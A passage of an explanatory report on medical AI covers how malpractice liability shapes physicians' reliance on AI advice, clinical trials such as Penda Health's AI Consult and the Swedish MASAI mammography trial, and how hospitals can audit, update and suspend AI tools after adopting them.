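
Courts have decided few such cases, so most of the evidence comes from members of the public who read about invented lawsuits. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. *NEJM AI* published the experiment in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

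More than 1,300 people took part. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the patient suffered irreversible damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Both figures were lower when the AI had also found nothing. Neither 72.9% nor 78.7% alone measures the AI's effect, since many jurors would blame a radiologist for a missed bleed regardless of what the AI found.

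Fewer participants sided against the radiologist after learning the AI's error rate, and they had good reason to change their minds. Jurors at a trial see one patient for whom the flag was right, because nobody sues over a false alarm that the radiologist dismissed. In the example above, however, 99 of 108 flags are wrong.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment, with 282 participants, in which the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of the mock jurors thought a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in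 both cases, so the second reading reduced the legal risk without helping the patient. If it cut the doctor's personal cost in proportion, from 10 units to about 7, her treatment threshold would rise only from 4.8% to 5.5%, so most of the pressure to treat would remain.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) is an earlier study of treatment rather than diagnosis. It analysed answers that 1,356 American adults gave in 2020. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose harmed her. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher rating suggests less risk of liability.

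Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023–2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide cases.

| Participants | Standard advice accepted | Standard advice rejected | Nonstandard advice accepted | Nonstandard advice rejected |
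|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–2024 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

A physician who rejects standard advice gives nonstandard care, so the second column combines two reasons for blame. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose separates them. In 2020, Americans rated a physician 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose given, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. In 2023, they still preferred physicians who followed the AI, but by only 0.42 points for either dose. Among German adults, the difference was 0.30 for the standard dose and 0.07 for the nonstandard dose.

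Both papers conclude that malpractice law is less of a barrier to medical AI than legal scholars had feared. That seems right for these scenarios, since no group rated a physician much lower for accepting nonstandard advice than for rejecting it. The result is less reassuring for patients because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, the AI was wrong in the scenarios where the physician accepted its advice and right where the physician rejected it. American participants therefore judged physicians who followed wrong AI advice less harshly than those who rejected correct advice, although the patient was harmed in both cases. If real juries do the same, they reward physicians for relying too much on AI, a tendency known as automation bias.

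The ratings may not match how real claims are decided, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, and many claims settle before trial. The ratings also don't measure how often a doctor would face a claim.

### A model of AI design and the physician's choice

Liability can change how AI tools are designed as well as how doctors decide. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models liability under a 2024 US rule and leaves out malpractice. The rule bars healthcare providers who receive federal funds from using clinical algorithms in ways that discriminate by race, sex, age, disability and similar traits. Providers must make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of their tools use these traits and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule was still in force in October 2026, although a presidential order directs agencies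 to give low priority to enforcement against unintended unequal effects.

In the model, a physician must choose between two treatments, one of which is right. A company sells her an AI that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients, because accuracy for that group costs more to improve. Consulting the AI costs the patient something and earns the physician a fee. If she follows wrong advice about a disadvantaged patient, she pays a penalty, unless the AI is equally accurate for both groups. That exception is a simplification, because the rule does not guarantee it.

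The physician moves last, so the analysis starts with her. Let *α* be the chance, in her view, that the first treatment is right, and let *ρ* be the AI's accuracy. Let *k* be the net cost of consulting the AI and *ℓ* the penalty as she weighs it, both as fractions of the benefit of the right treatment. She consults the AI about a disadvantaged patient only if

(1 − *ρ*)(1 + *ℓ*) + *k* < *α* < *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*)*ℓ* − *k*

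With 80% accuracy, a net cost of 0.05 and no penalty, the clinician consults the AI when *α* is between 25% and 75%. A penalty of 0.5 narrows the range to between 35% and 65%. Disadvantaged patients then get AI support less often, although the AI hasn't changed.

The company earns money each time she uses the AI, so it responds by making the AI more accurate for those patients. If the penalty is high enough, the company switches to a design that is equally accurate for everyone.

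The main conclusion is that AI use for disadvantaged patients can first fall and then recover as liability rises. This happens only for some values of the company's costs and fees, and under the model's formulas the fall is then less than about 4 percentage points. A second conclusion is that requiring equal accuracy for both groups can leave both worse off. The company may comply mostly by making the AI worse for the advantaged group, while the physician's fee still encourages her to consult it too often.

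In this model, a physician who consults the AI always follows it. That result depends on her being able to choose not to consult it, but a radiologist whose software marks every scan doesn't have that choice. The model also penalises following wrong advice, while the mock jurors penalised rejecting correct advice. The model therefore can't predict when doctors will override a flag.

### A model of sharing liability with a platform

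In *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, Xiao (2026) models how an online clinic would divide the cost of errors with its physicians. In the model, a physician can confirm the AI's diagnosis in 5 minutes and be right 90% of the time, or make her own in 10 minutes and be right 95% of the time. An error costs $2,000, and she pays a share *s* of it. Her effort is worth $50 per case with the AI and $110 without it.

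Her expected cost per case is therefore 50 + 200*s* with the AI and 110 + 100*s* without it. The two are equal at *s* = 0.60, so she works independently only if she bears more than 60% of the loss. If an error cost $4,000, that threshold would fall to 30%.

The platform first chooses *s*, the share of liability that physicians bear. With 50 patients an hour and five physicians using the AI, the platform's part of the losses is 10,000(1 − *s*) dollars an hour. Xiao assumes that shifting liability onto physicians has legal and administrative costs of 12,500*s*² dollars an hour. The sum is lowest at *s* = 0.40, so the platform chooses that share, and the physicians confirm the AI's answers and make 5 errors an hour instead of 2.5.

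That arrangement saves the platform money but costs more overall. Counting all losses from errors, plus waiting and pay, it costs about $12,100 an hour, compared with about $8,600 for independent diagnosis by 11 physicians under the same formulas. Including the physicians' extra effort removes most of the difference.

Xiao chose the figures partly so that both ways of working would appear in the results, so 0.40 and 0.60 are not estimates for any real clinic. The most important assumption is that physicians are more accurate without the AI. If they were more accurate with it, they would use it whatever their share of the liability, and shifting liability between them and the platform would not change how they diagnose.

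### Who is responsible now

In the United States, a medical board can discipline a doctor or take away her licence, and a court can award damages to the patient. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy of the boards' national federation (FSMB), makes the doctor "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any harm. Under the policy, she should be ready to justify following the AI's advice. If she departs from it, she should document why, and her reason should generally be that following the advice would fall short of the standard of care.

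State boards have taken the same position. Oregon Medical Board's *Artificial Augmented Intelligence* holds doctors responsible for the care they provide, regardless of who introduced the AI, and the New Mexico Medical Board (2025) also holds its licensees responsible. This leaves a gap in responsibility when an AI acts without a doctor, as in Utah's prescription programmes. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* describes a review that will focus on such systems.

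Malpractice law generally holds the physician responsible for negligence, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Hospitals may share the risk, but developers' exposure is limited. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That outcome depended on one contract, so it doesn't settle the question for other developers. Anderson has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits so far, so doctors may be reacting to a threat of unknown size.

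### Keeping responsibility with the physician or sharing it

The best argument for keeping responsibility with the physician is that she can often prevent the error. Unlike the developer, she can ask the patient another question or order a test. If she were not liable for following wrong advice, she would have less reason to check it. Patients also benefit from having one identifiable person who answers for their care, since otherwise the hospital and the developer can each blame the other.

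But the physician can't prevent every error. She may have no way to verify the AI's output, a problem that *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) raises about the boards' policy. The hospital chooses the software and decides how many cases she must read in an hour. Only the developer can correct a flaw that affects every hospital using the product. When the physician alone pays for errors, the developer loses money from its mistakes only if she stops using the AI, as in the model by Luan and colleagues.

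The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, called in November 2026 for laws protecting doctors who use AI as intended. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be liable for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose how well their products perform. The AMA has an interest in moving liability away from its members, but whoever requires doctors to use a tool should bear some of the cost of its errors.

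A legal shield could still make defensive decisions more common if it protected only doctors who followed the AI. A doctor would then lose nothing by following a wrong AI but would still lose 10 units by overriding a correct one. A better rule would judge either decision by what she knew at the time, including how often the AI's flags are wrong. It would also hold the developer responsible for error rates it concealed and the hospital responsible for leaving her no time to check.

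## Trials in working clinics and monitoring after adoption

Most experiments described so far used written cases, old images or invented patients, so a wrong answer hurt nobody. A hospital wants to know whether its own patients do better, and fewer errors in the notes don't guarantee that.

At Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, safety concerns were much more common than clear harm. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of its consultations from 2024. In 547 of them (37%), they found a safety concern in the clinician's notes that was present before any AI advice, most often an unsuitable drug or a serious diagnosis that the clinician had not considered. They thought harm was certain in only 42 of these cases, and unlikely or impossible in more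 than half. In a later trial that followed patients at the same clinics for two weeks, treatment failed in about 2%, and fewer than 0.5% went into hospital or died.

Many errors do no harm because most coughs and fevers clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. Patients who don't recover often come back and have the mistake corrected. Other errors do harm that appears too late for a study to count. A Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that an AI had prompted her to refer a child with a suspected heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She said he "would have just gone home" otherwise. If he had, a two-week follow-up might well have recorded nothing wrong.

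Suppose an AI prevents 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 patients, and one in 50 of those errors would have made treatment fail within two weeks. The AI then prevents about one treatment failure per 1,000 patients. In a trial with 5,000 patients in each group and a 2% failure rate without the AI, we would expect about 95 failures in the AI group and 100 in the other. Chance alone would typically produce a difference about twice that size.

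### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who are not physicians but diagnose and prescribe after three years of training. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the clinicians' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns advice. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get the advice.

Agweyu and colleagues' reviewers judged 115 of that version's 1,469 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and 67 of these appeared to influence the final notes. In 118 consultations, the advice reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's original notes. So the AI reduced or removed about 1.8 risks for each one it introduced, and was worth having only if an introduced risk was less than 1.8 times as bad as a removed one. The researchers found no patients injured by the harmful advice. Some of the AI's mistakes came from unfamiliarity with the setting. It read "FGC", local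 shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

The second version checks the notes automatically at each stage of the visit. A green signal means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits made after Penda gave this version to about half of its clinicians. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the AI rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows results from the main study period, with error rates calculated from the published reductions.

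| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) | 13.9 |

The interval for diagnosis corresponds to one error avoided in every 12 to 42 visits. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained a diagnostic error, with agreement of only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That makes the absolute error rates doubtful, but random disagreement would tend to hide a real improvement rather than create one. A bigger worry is that the raters saw only the notes, so an AI that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the same care look better. OpenAI funded the study,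 and several of its employees were among the researchers.

When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

These gains came from the software combined with Penda's efforts to get clinicians to act on its warnings. In the first month, clinicians using the software left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who never saw the warnings. Penda then coached them, appointed an enthusiastic colleague at each clinic to help, and told each clinician how they ranked against others. The rate fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the AI. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. A clinic that bought the software without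 the coaching might benefit much less.

In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

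Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI support (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it (interval 0.55 to 1.08). That is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The direction probably changed because the two groups were split unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics where more of the patients had AI support, the raw comparison makes the AI look worse than it is. The adjusted estimate is better, but it is still compatible with the AI making no difference.

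The trial is good evidence that the tool has no dramatic benefit, but it could have missed a small one. It was large enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which few medical tools achieve. Under the researchers' assumptions, detecting a 23% fall, roughly what the adjusted estimate suggests, would take about 40,000 patients. Detecting a 16% fall, which would match the reduction in diagnostic errors in the 2025 study, would take more than 80,000. Deaths and hospital stays were rarer, affecting 0.3% of patients with AI and 0.4% without it. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) estimates that detecting modest effects on such outcomes could take more than 100,000 patients.

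The decisions recorded in clinicians' notes did improve. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the AI (interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). Clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so these figures have the same weakness as those from 2025.

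The patients might have gained more if clinicians had followed more of the advice. Expert reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 responses with red warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe. Clinicians fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The reviewers thought 72% of these choices were unjustified. Since so little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified choices were presumably failures to act on good advice (automation neglect). A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but patients wouldn't benefit from advice that clinicians don't follow.

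Running the AI cost $0.04 per patient, excluding the cost of building the software and coaching clinicians. Clinicians with the AI prescribed antibiotics about as often as those without it, but spending on the drugs was $0.15 lower per patient (interval $0.04 to $0.25), perhaps because they chose cheaper ones. The researchers made this and several other comparisons after the fact, so the difference could be due to chance. The running cost comes to $40 per 1,000 patients, or $8 per treatment failure avoided if the AI really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients. At that price, the decision to adopt the AI depends almost entirely on whether it helps or harms patients.

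### The Swedish mammography trial

Screening trials can show more because everyone has the same test for the same disease. In the MASAI trial from the first section, for example, an AI chose which mammograms two radiologists should read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years if that mammogram was the woman's last screening. The table combines results from both papers, with the counts of false alarms and interval cancers calculated from the published figures.

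| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found later | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers per woman screened than standard reading, with almost no extra false alarms. Later cancers occurred at 0.88 times the rate in the standard group (interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it could not plausibly raise that rate by more than 20%. It narrowly met this criterion, since the upper end of the interval was an 18% increase.

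Because women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in the AI-supported group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the remaining 65 may be due to chance. Others are probably cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, and some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Those last cases are overdiagnosis, and in error-cost terms, treating one resembles acting on a false alarm that nobody recognises.

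This matters for the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, because the calculation counts every extra cancer as a success. Encouragingly, 53 of the extra cancers found at screening were invasive, and the later cancers in the AI-supported group were less often invasive or larger than 2 cm. But, as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The case for adopting the AI doesn't depend on the extra cancers it finds. If the true rate of later cancers were at the worst end of the interval, 18% higher than with standard reading, the AI would miss 0.32 more cancers per 1,000 women. That harm is about 3 units, or £4,500 at £1,500 per unit. The AI saves radiologists about 920 readings per 1,000 women, so the time saved is worth more than the harm if a reading costs more than about £5. A screening programme with too few radiologists has an even stronger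 reason to adopt it.

Routine screening has also found more cancers with AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Danish screening found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with AI, compared with 7.0 before, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and about the same share of women had to return for more tests. Neither comparison was randomized, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gain.

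### Tests, spending and time

Microsoft's MAI-DxO lowered the cost of tests in simulated cases. The best hospital trials of software meant to do the same had less encouraging results, although that software was much simpler. It looked up expert ratings of how appropriate a scan was for a given symptom and suggested alternatives.

Barkhausen, Dijk and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imaging Requests*, tested decision support software in 26 departments of three German university hospitals, which made 65,764 scored requests. Inappropriate requests fell from 7.6% to 6.4% in the 13 departments that got the software and from 6.3% to 5.2% in the 13 that did not. The difference between the two changes was not statistically significant. A simple before-and-after study would have made the software look responsible for a fall that also happened without it.

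Fewer requests were inappropriate than the 20% the researchers had expected, so there was less waste to remove. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests* reports that few physicians changed a request after a warning, and some switched to a less appropriate scan. There was no notable difference in radiation or costs, and every department stopped using the software when the trial ended.

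The software was also hard to install and use. Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging* that installing it took 26 months instead of the planned two. Physicians had to pick a reason for the scan from long menus that lacked common reasons, such as a check after surgery. A fourth hospital let physicians type the reason freely, but the software could score only 16% of its requests, and the researchers excluded that hospital. A language model could probably read those requests, but physicians would still need to be persuaded to change them.

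An earlier American trial found a small effect. Doyle, Abraham and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, randomly assigned 3,511 doctors and other clinicians in Wisconsin to order scans with or without pop-up warnings for a year. Clinicians without warnings ordered an average of 17 scans that would have triggered one, and the warnings cut this by 1.1, or 6% (interval 0.1 to 2.1). The total number of expensive scans did not change significantly, but the interval ran from about 5% fewer to 2% more, so the trial could easily have missed a real fall of 1%.

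Some of that 6% may not represent better care. A clinician who changes the reason for a head scan from "headache" to "thunderclap headache" raises the scan's rating from 3 to 9 out of 9 and avoids the warning. The patient gets the same scan, and the hospital's records show one fewer inappropriate request.

A good AI can also increase testing. In the 2025 Kenyan study, clinicians with AI Consult were less likely to leave out an important test. The trial's spending comparison covered only medicines, so it doesn't show how total spending changed.

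Saving physicians time is easier than improving their accuracy. In the ALLIANCE trial by Kremer and colleagues, 82 physicians from seven hospitals diagnosed complex rheumatology cases with either ordinary search tools or Prof. Valmed, a certified AI system. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the search tools. Physicians took 94 seconds per case with the AI and 206 without it.

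Reaching the same accuracy in less than half the time is a benefit if the accuracy really is the same, though Yesil Science warns that the AI speeds up confident mistakes. If a doctor's time costs £90 an hour, the 112 seconds saved are worth about £2.80. At the running example's prices, one extra missed case in every 5,000 or so patients would cancel that saving, and no trial with 82 physicians could detect so small a change. A hospital that adopts such software to save time therefore needs to keep counting errors.

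### Google's AMIE before an appointment

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* tested AMIE at a large primary care practice in Boston in 2025. The 100 patients discussed their symptoms with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Each patient's clinician received the conversation and a summary listing possible diagnoses.

The supervising physicians had instructions to stop a conversation if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or others, became very distressed, asked to stop, or was at risk of clinical harm from what AMIE wrote. They never had to in 100 conversations, but the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3.6%. The study excluded pregnant patients, mental health problems and anyone clinic staff thought needed emergency care, so the rate could be higher in ordinary use.

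Eight weeks later, researchers checked each patient's record for the final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%. Independent raters found AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as good overall as the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. An AI with good medical knowledge but no information about the clinic's resources might propose impractical or poor-value plans, which would affect spending on tests.

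The clinicians could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis, so the comparison doesn't show how well each would do alone or how often they would make the same error. The study also had no group of patients who skipped the chat, so it can't show whether AMIE helped anyone get a better diagnosis. The results show that a larger trial with close supervision would be reasonable.

### Which cases to verify after adoption

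No trial can predict how an AI will perform at a different hospital, with different patients and a later version of the software, so someone has to keep checking its performance. They must first decide which cases to check.

A hospital should investigate every serious harm, but serious harms are too rare to reveal most problems. The AI's warnings can help the hospital choose which other visits to check, but they miss some errors. In the 2025 Kenyan study, raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis and 21% of those that ended with a green one. The hospital therefore needs to check some visits of both kinds.

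Checking only the patients on whom the doctor and the AI disagree isn't enough either, because it misses every error they share. In the earlier example, if their errors are independent, the doctor and the AI agree on 809 of 1,000 patients and are both wrong about 12 of those. If their errors overlap, they agree on 905 and are both wrong about 60. A hospital that establishes the true diagnosis for a random 200 of the patients they agree on would find about 3 shared errors in the first case and 13 in the second. Repeating the check every few months would show whether shared errors are becoming more common.

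The count works only if the doctor's judgement is independent of the AI's. Korom and colleagues describe a "shadow mode", in which AI Consult analyses a visit and stores its advice without showing it to the clinician. Using it on a small random share of visits would allow the paired-error audit to continue after adoption, but those patients would lose the benefit of the advice. At the average response rates used earlier, hiding the advice in 200 visits would mean a loss of 6 to 9 units. Asking the doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the advice avoids that loss but takes more time.

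Independent reviewers are also worth paying for. Penda's own staff checked 100 responses from the first version of AI Consult and found none unsafe. A later audit by Agweyu and colleagues found that 7.8% of responses were potentially harmful. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 would be below one in 1,000. The two reviews covered different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in the reviewers' standards.

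### Overrides, tests and software updates

It is easy to measure how often clinicians override advice, but a rise can mean either that they have stopped paying attention or that the advice has got worse. When clinicians ignored Penda's red warnings, Penda reviewed the warnings, found them generally sound, and concluded that it had to change how clinicians responded. A hospital should therefore have reviewers judge a sample of both accepted and rejected advice, and report separately the share of correct advice and the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow.

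The number of tests per confirmed diagnosis can mislead too. In the earlier example with three risk groups, testing all 1,000 patients finds 90 of the 100 who are ill, or one for every 11 tests. Testing only the 100 patients with a 55% chance of disease finds one for every 2 tests, but it leaves 45 ill patients in the other groups untested. A hospital that tracked only this ratio would reward doctors for missing cases, so it also needs to track the number of missed cases and the total number of tests, which relabelling requests doesn't change.

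An AI can also perform badly in routine use without anyone noticing. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using. When researchers tested it independently, its AUROC was only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

Updates create a further risk because a new version can be better on average but worse for some patients. Penda can replace the language model behind AI Consult without rebuilding the software. Before switching, a hospital could run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past cases with known diagnoses and count the missed cases and false alarms that the new version adds or removes. The new version could then run in shadow mode before clinicians see its advice.

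Smaller changes need the same check. Penda found that the written instructions to the model largely determined how often red warnings appeared. An early set produced so many red warnings about incomplete histories that Penda had to relax the instructions. AI Consult's advice also began to arrive too late to act on when many clinicians used it at once, until engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds.

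### Loss of unaided skill

An AI that helps clinicians may leave them worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after AI came into routine use. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after.

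He classes this as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because it is a single before-and-after comparison. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have had less time for each examination. Distinguishing these explanations from a loss of skill would require a randomized trial, or at least a comparison with doctors who never used the AI.

Even if the whole fall is real, hospitals should not necessarily give up the AI. In two randomized trials that Sánchez also reviews, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If the rate falls by 6 points in examinations without AI, a rough calculation suggests that more patients would still have an adenoma found overall as long as doctors use AI in at least 30–40% of examinations. But the extra adenomas in the first trial were mostly small, and many of those would never become cancer.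 Doctors who have lost skill may also benefit less from the AI than the doctors in the trials did.

Clinicians can also learn from an AI's warnings. In the 2025 Kenyan study, the share of visits in which the AI's first check produced a red signal fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings, and stayed at 45–50% among those who did not. The clinicians who saw the warnings had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI flagged them. But they may partly have learned which details to include in their notes to avoid a red signal, and nobody tested how they later performed without the AI.

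A hospital can test whether its clinicians' unaided performance declines after it adopts an AI. It can run the AI in shadow mode, with the output hidden from clinicians, on a random share of visits and compare error rates on those visits from one year to the next. It also needs to follow some clinicians who don't use the AI. If unaided performance falls, regular sessions without the AI may help, though their value is untested.

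### When to suspend the AI

In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the AI at any time. The researchers had to tell the board about every death and other serious event within 48 hours. They set no numerical limit in advance, reasoning that clinicians still made every decision. A hospital that has already bought an AI needs a limit more, because the staff who chose the product may be slow to admit that it is failing.

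Some faults justify suspending the AI after a single case. For example, if an update makes it omit allergies from its summaries, every patient with an allergy is at risk until someone fixes it. Most problems appear only as a higher rate of ordinary errors, and for these the hospital needs to set an error rate at which it will suspend the AI.

Suppose doctors with AI support normally miss 10 ill patients per 1,000, as reader B does, and the hospital establishes the true diagnosis for 500 randomly chosen patients each month. It should find about 5 missed cases. The table shows how often different limits would lead to suspension.

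| Suspend if missed cases reach | Chance per month if nothing has changed | Chance per month if missed cases have doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.8% | 67% |
| 11 | 1.4% | 42% |
| 13 | 0.2% | 21% |

A limit of 11 would have about an 80% chance of catching the doubling within three months and a 15% chance of at least one needless suspension in a year. Choosing the limit is another trade-off between a missed case and a false alarm. A limit of 9 makes sense if the hospital can investigate and switch the AI back on within days, but 11 or more is better if a suspension would last months.

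A hospital that suspends the AI can keep it running in shadow mode to check whether a repair has worked before anyone relies on it again.

The hospital also has to be able to manage without the AI. A screening programme that had cut staff because the AI reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do would have too few radiologists if it suspended the AI, and might keep using a faulty one to avoid cancelling appointments. It should therefore arrange in advance for enough radiologists to take over, and subtract the cost of keeping them available from the savings.
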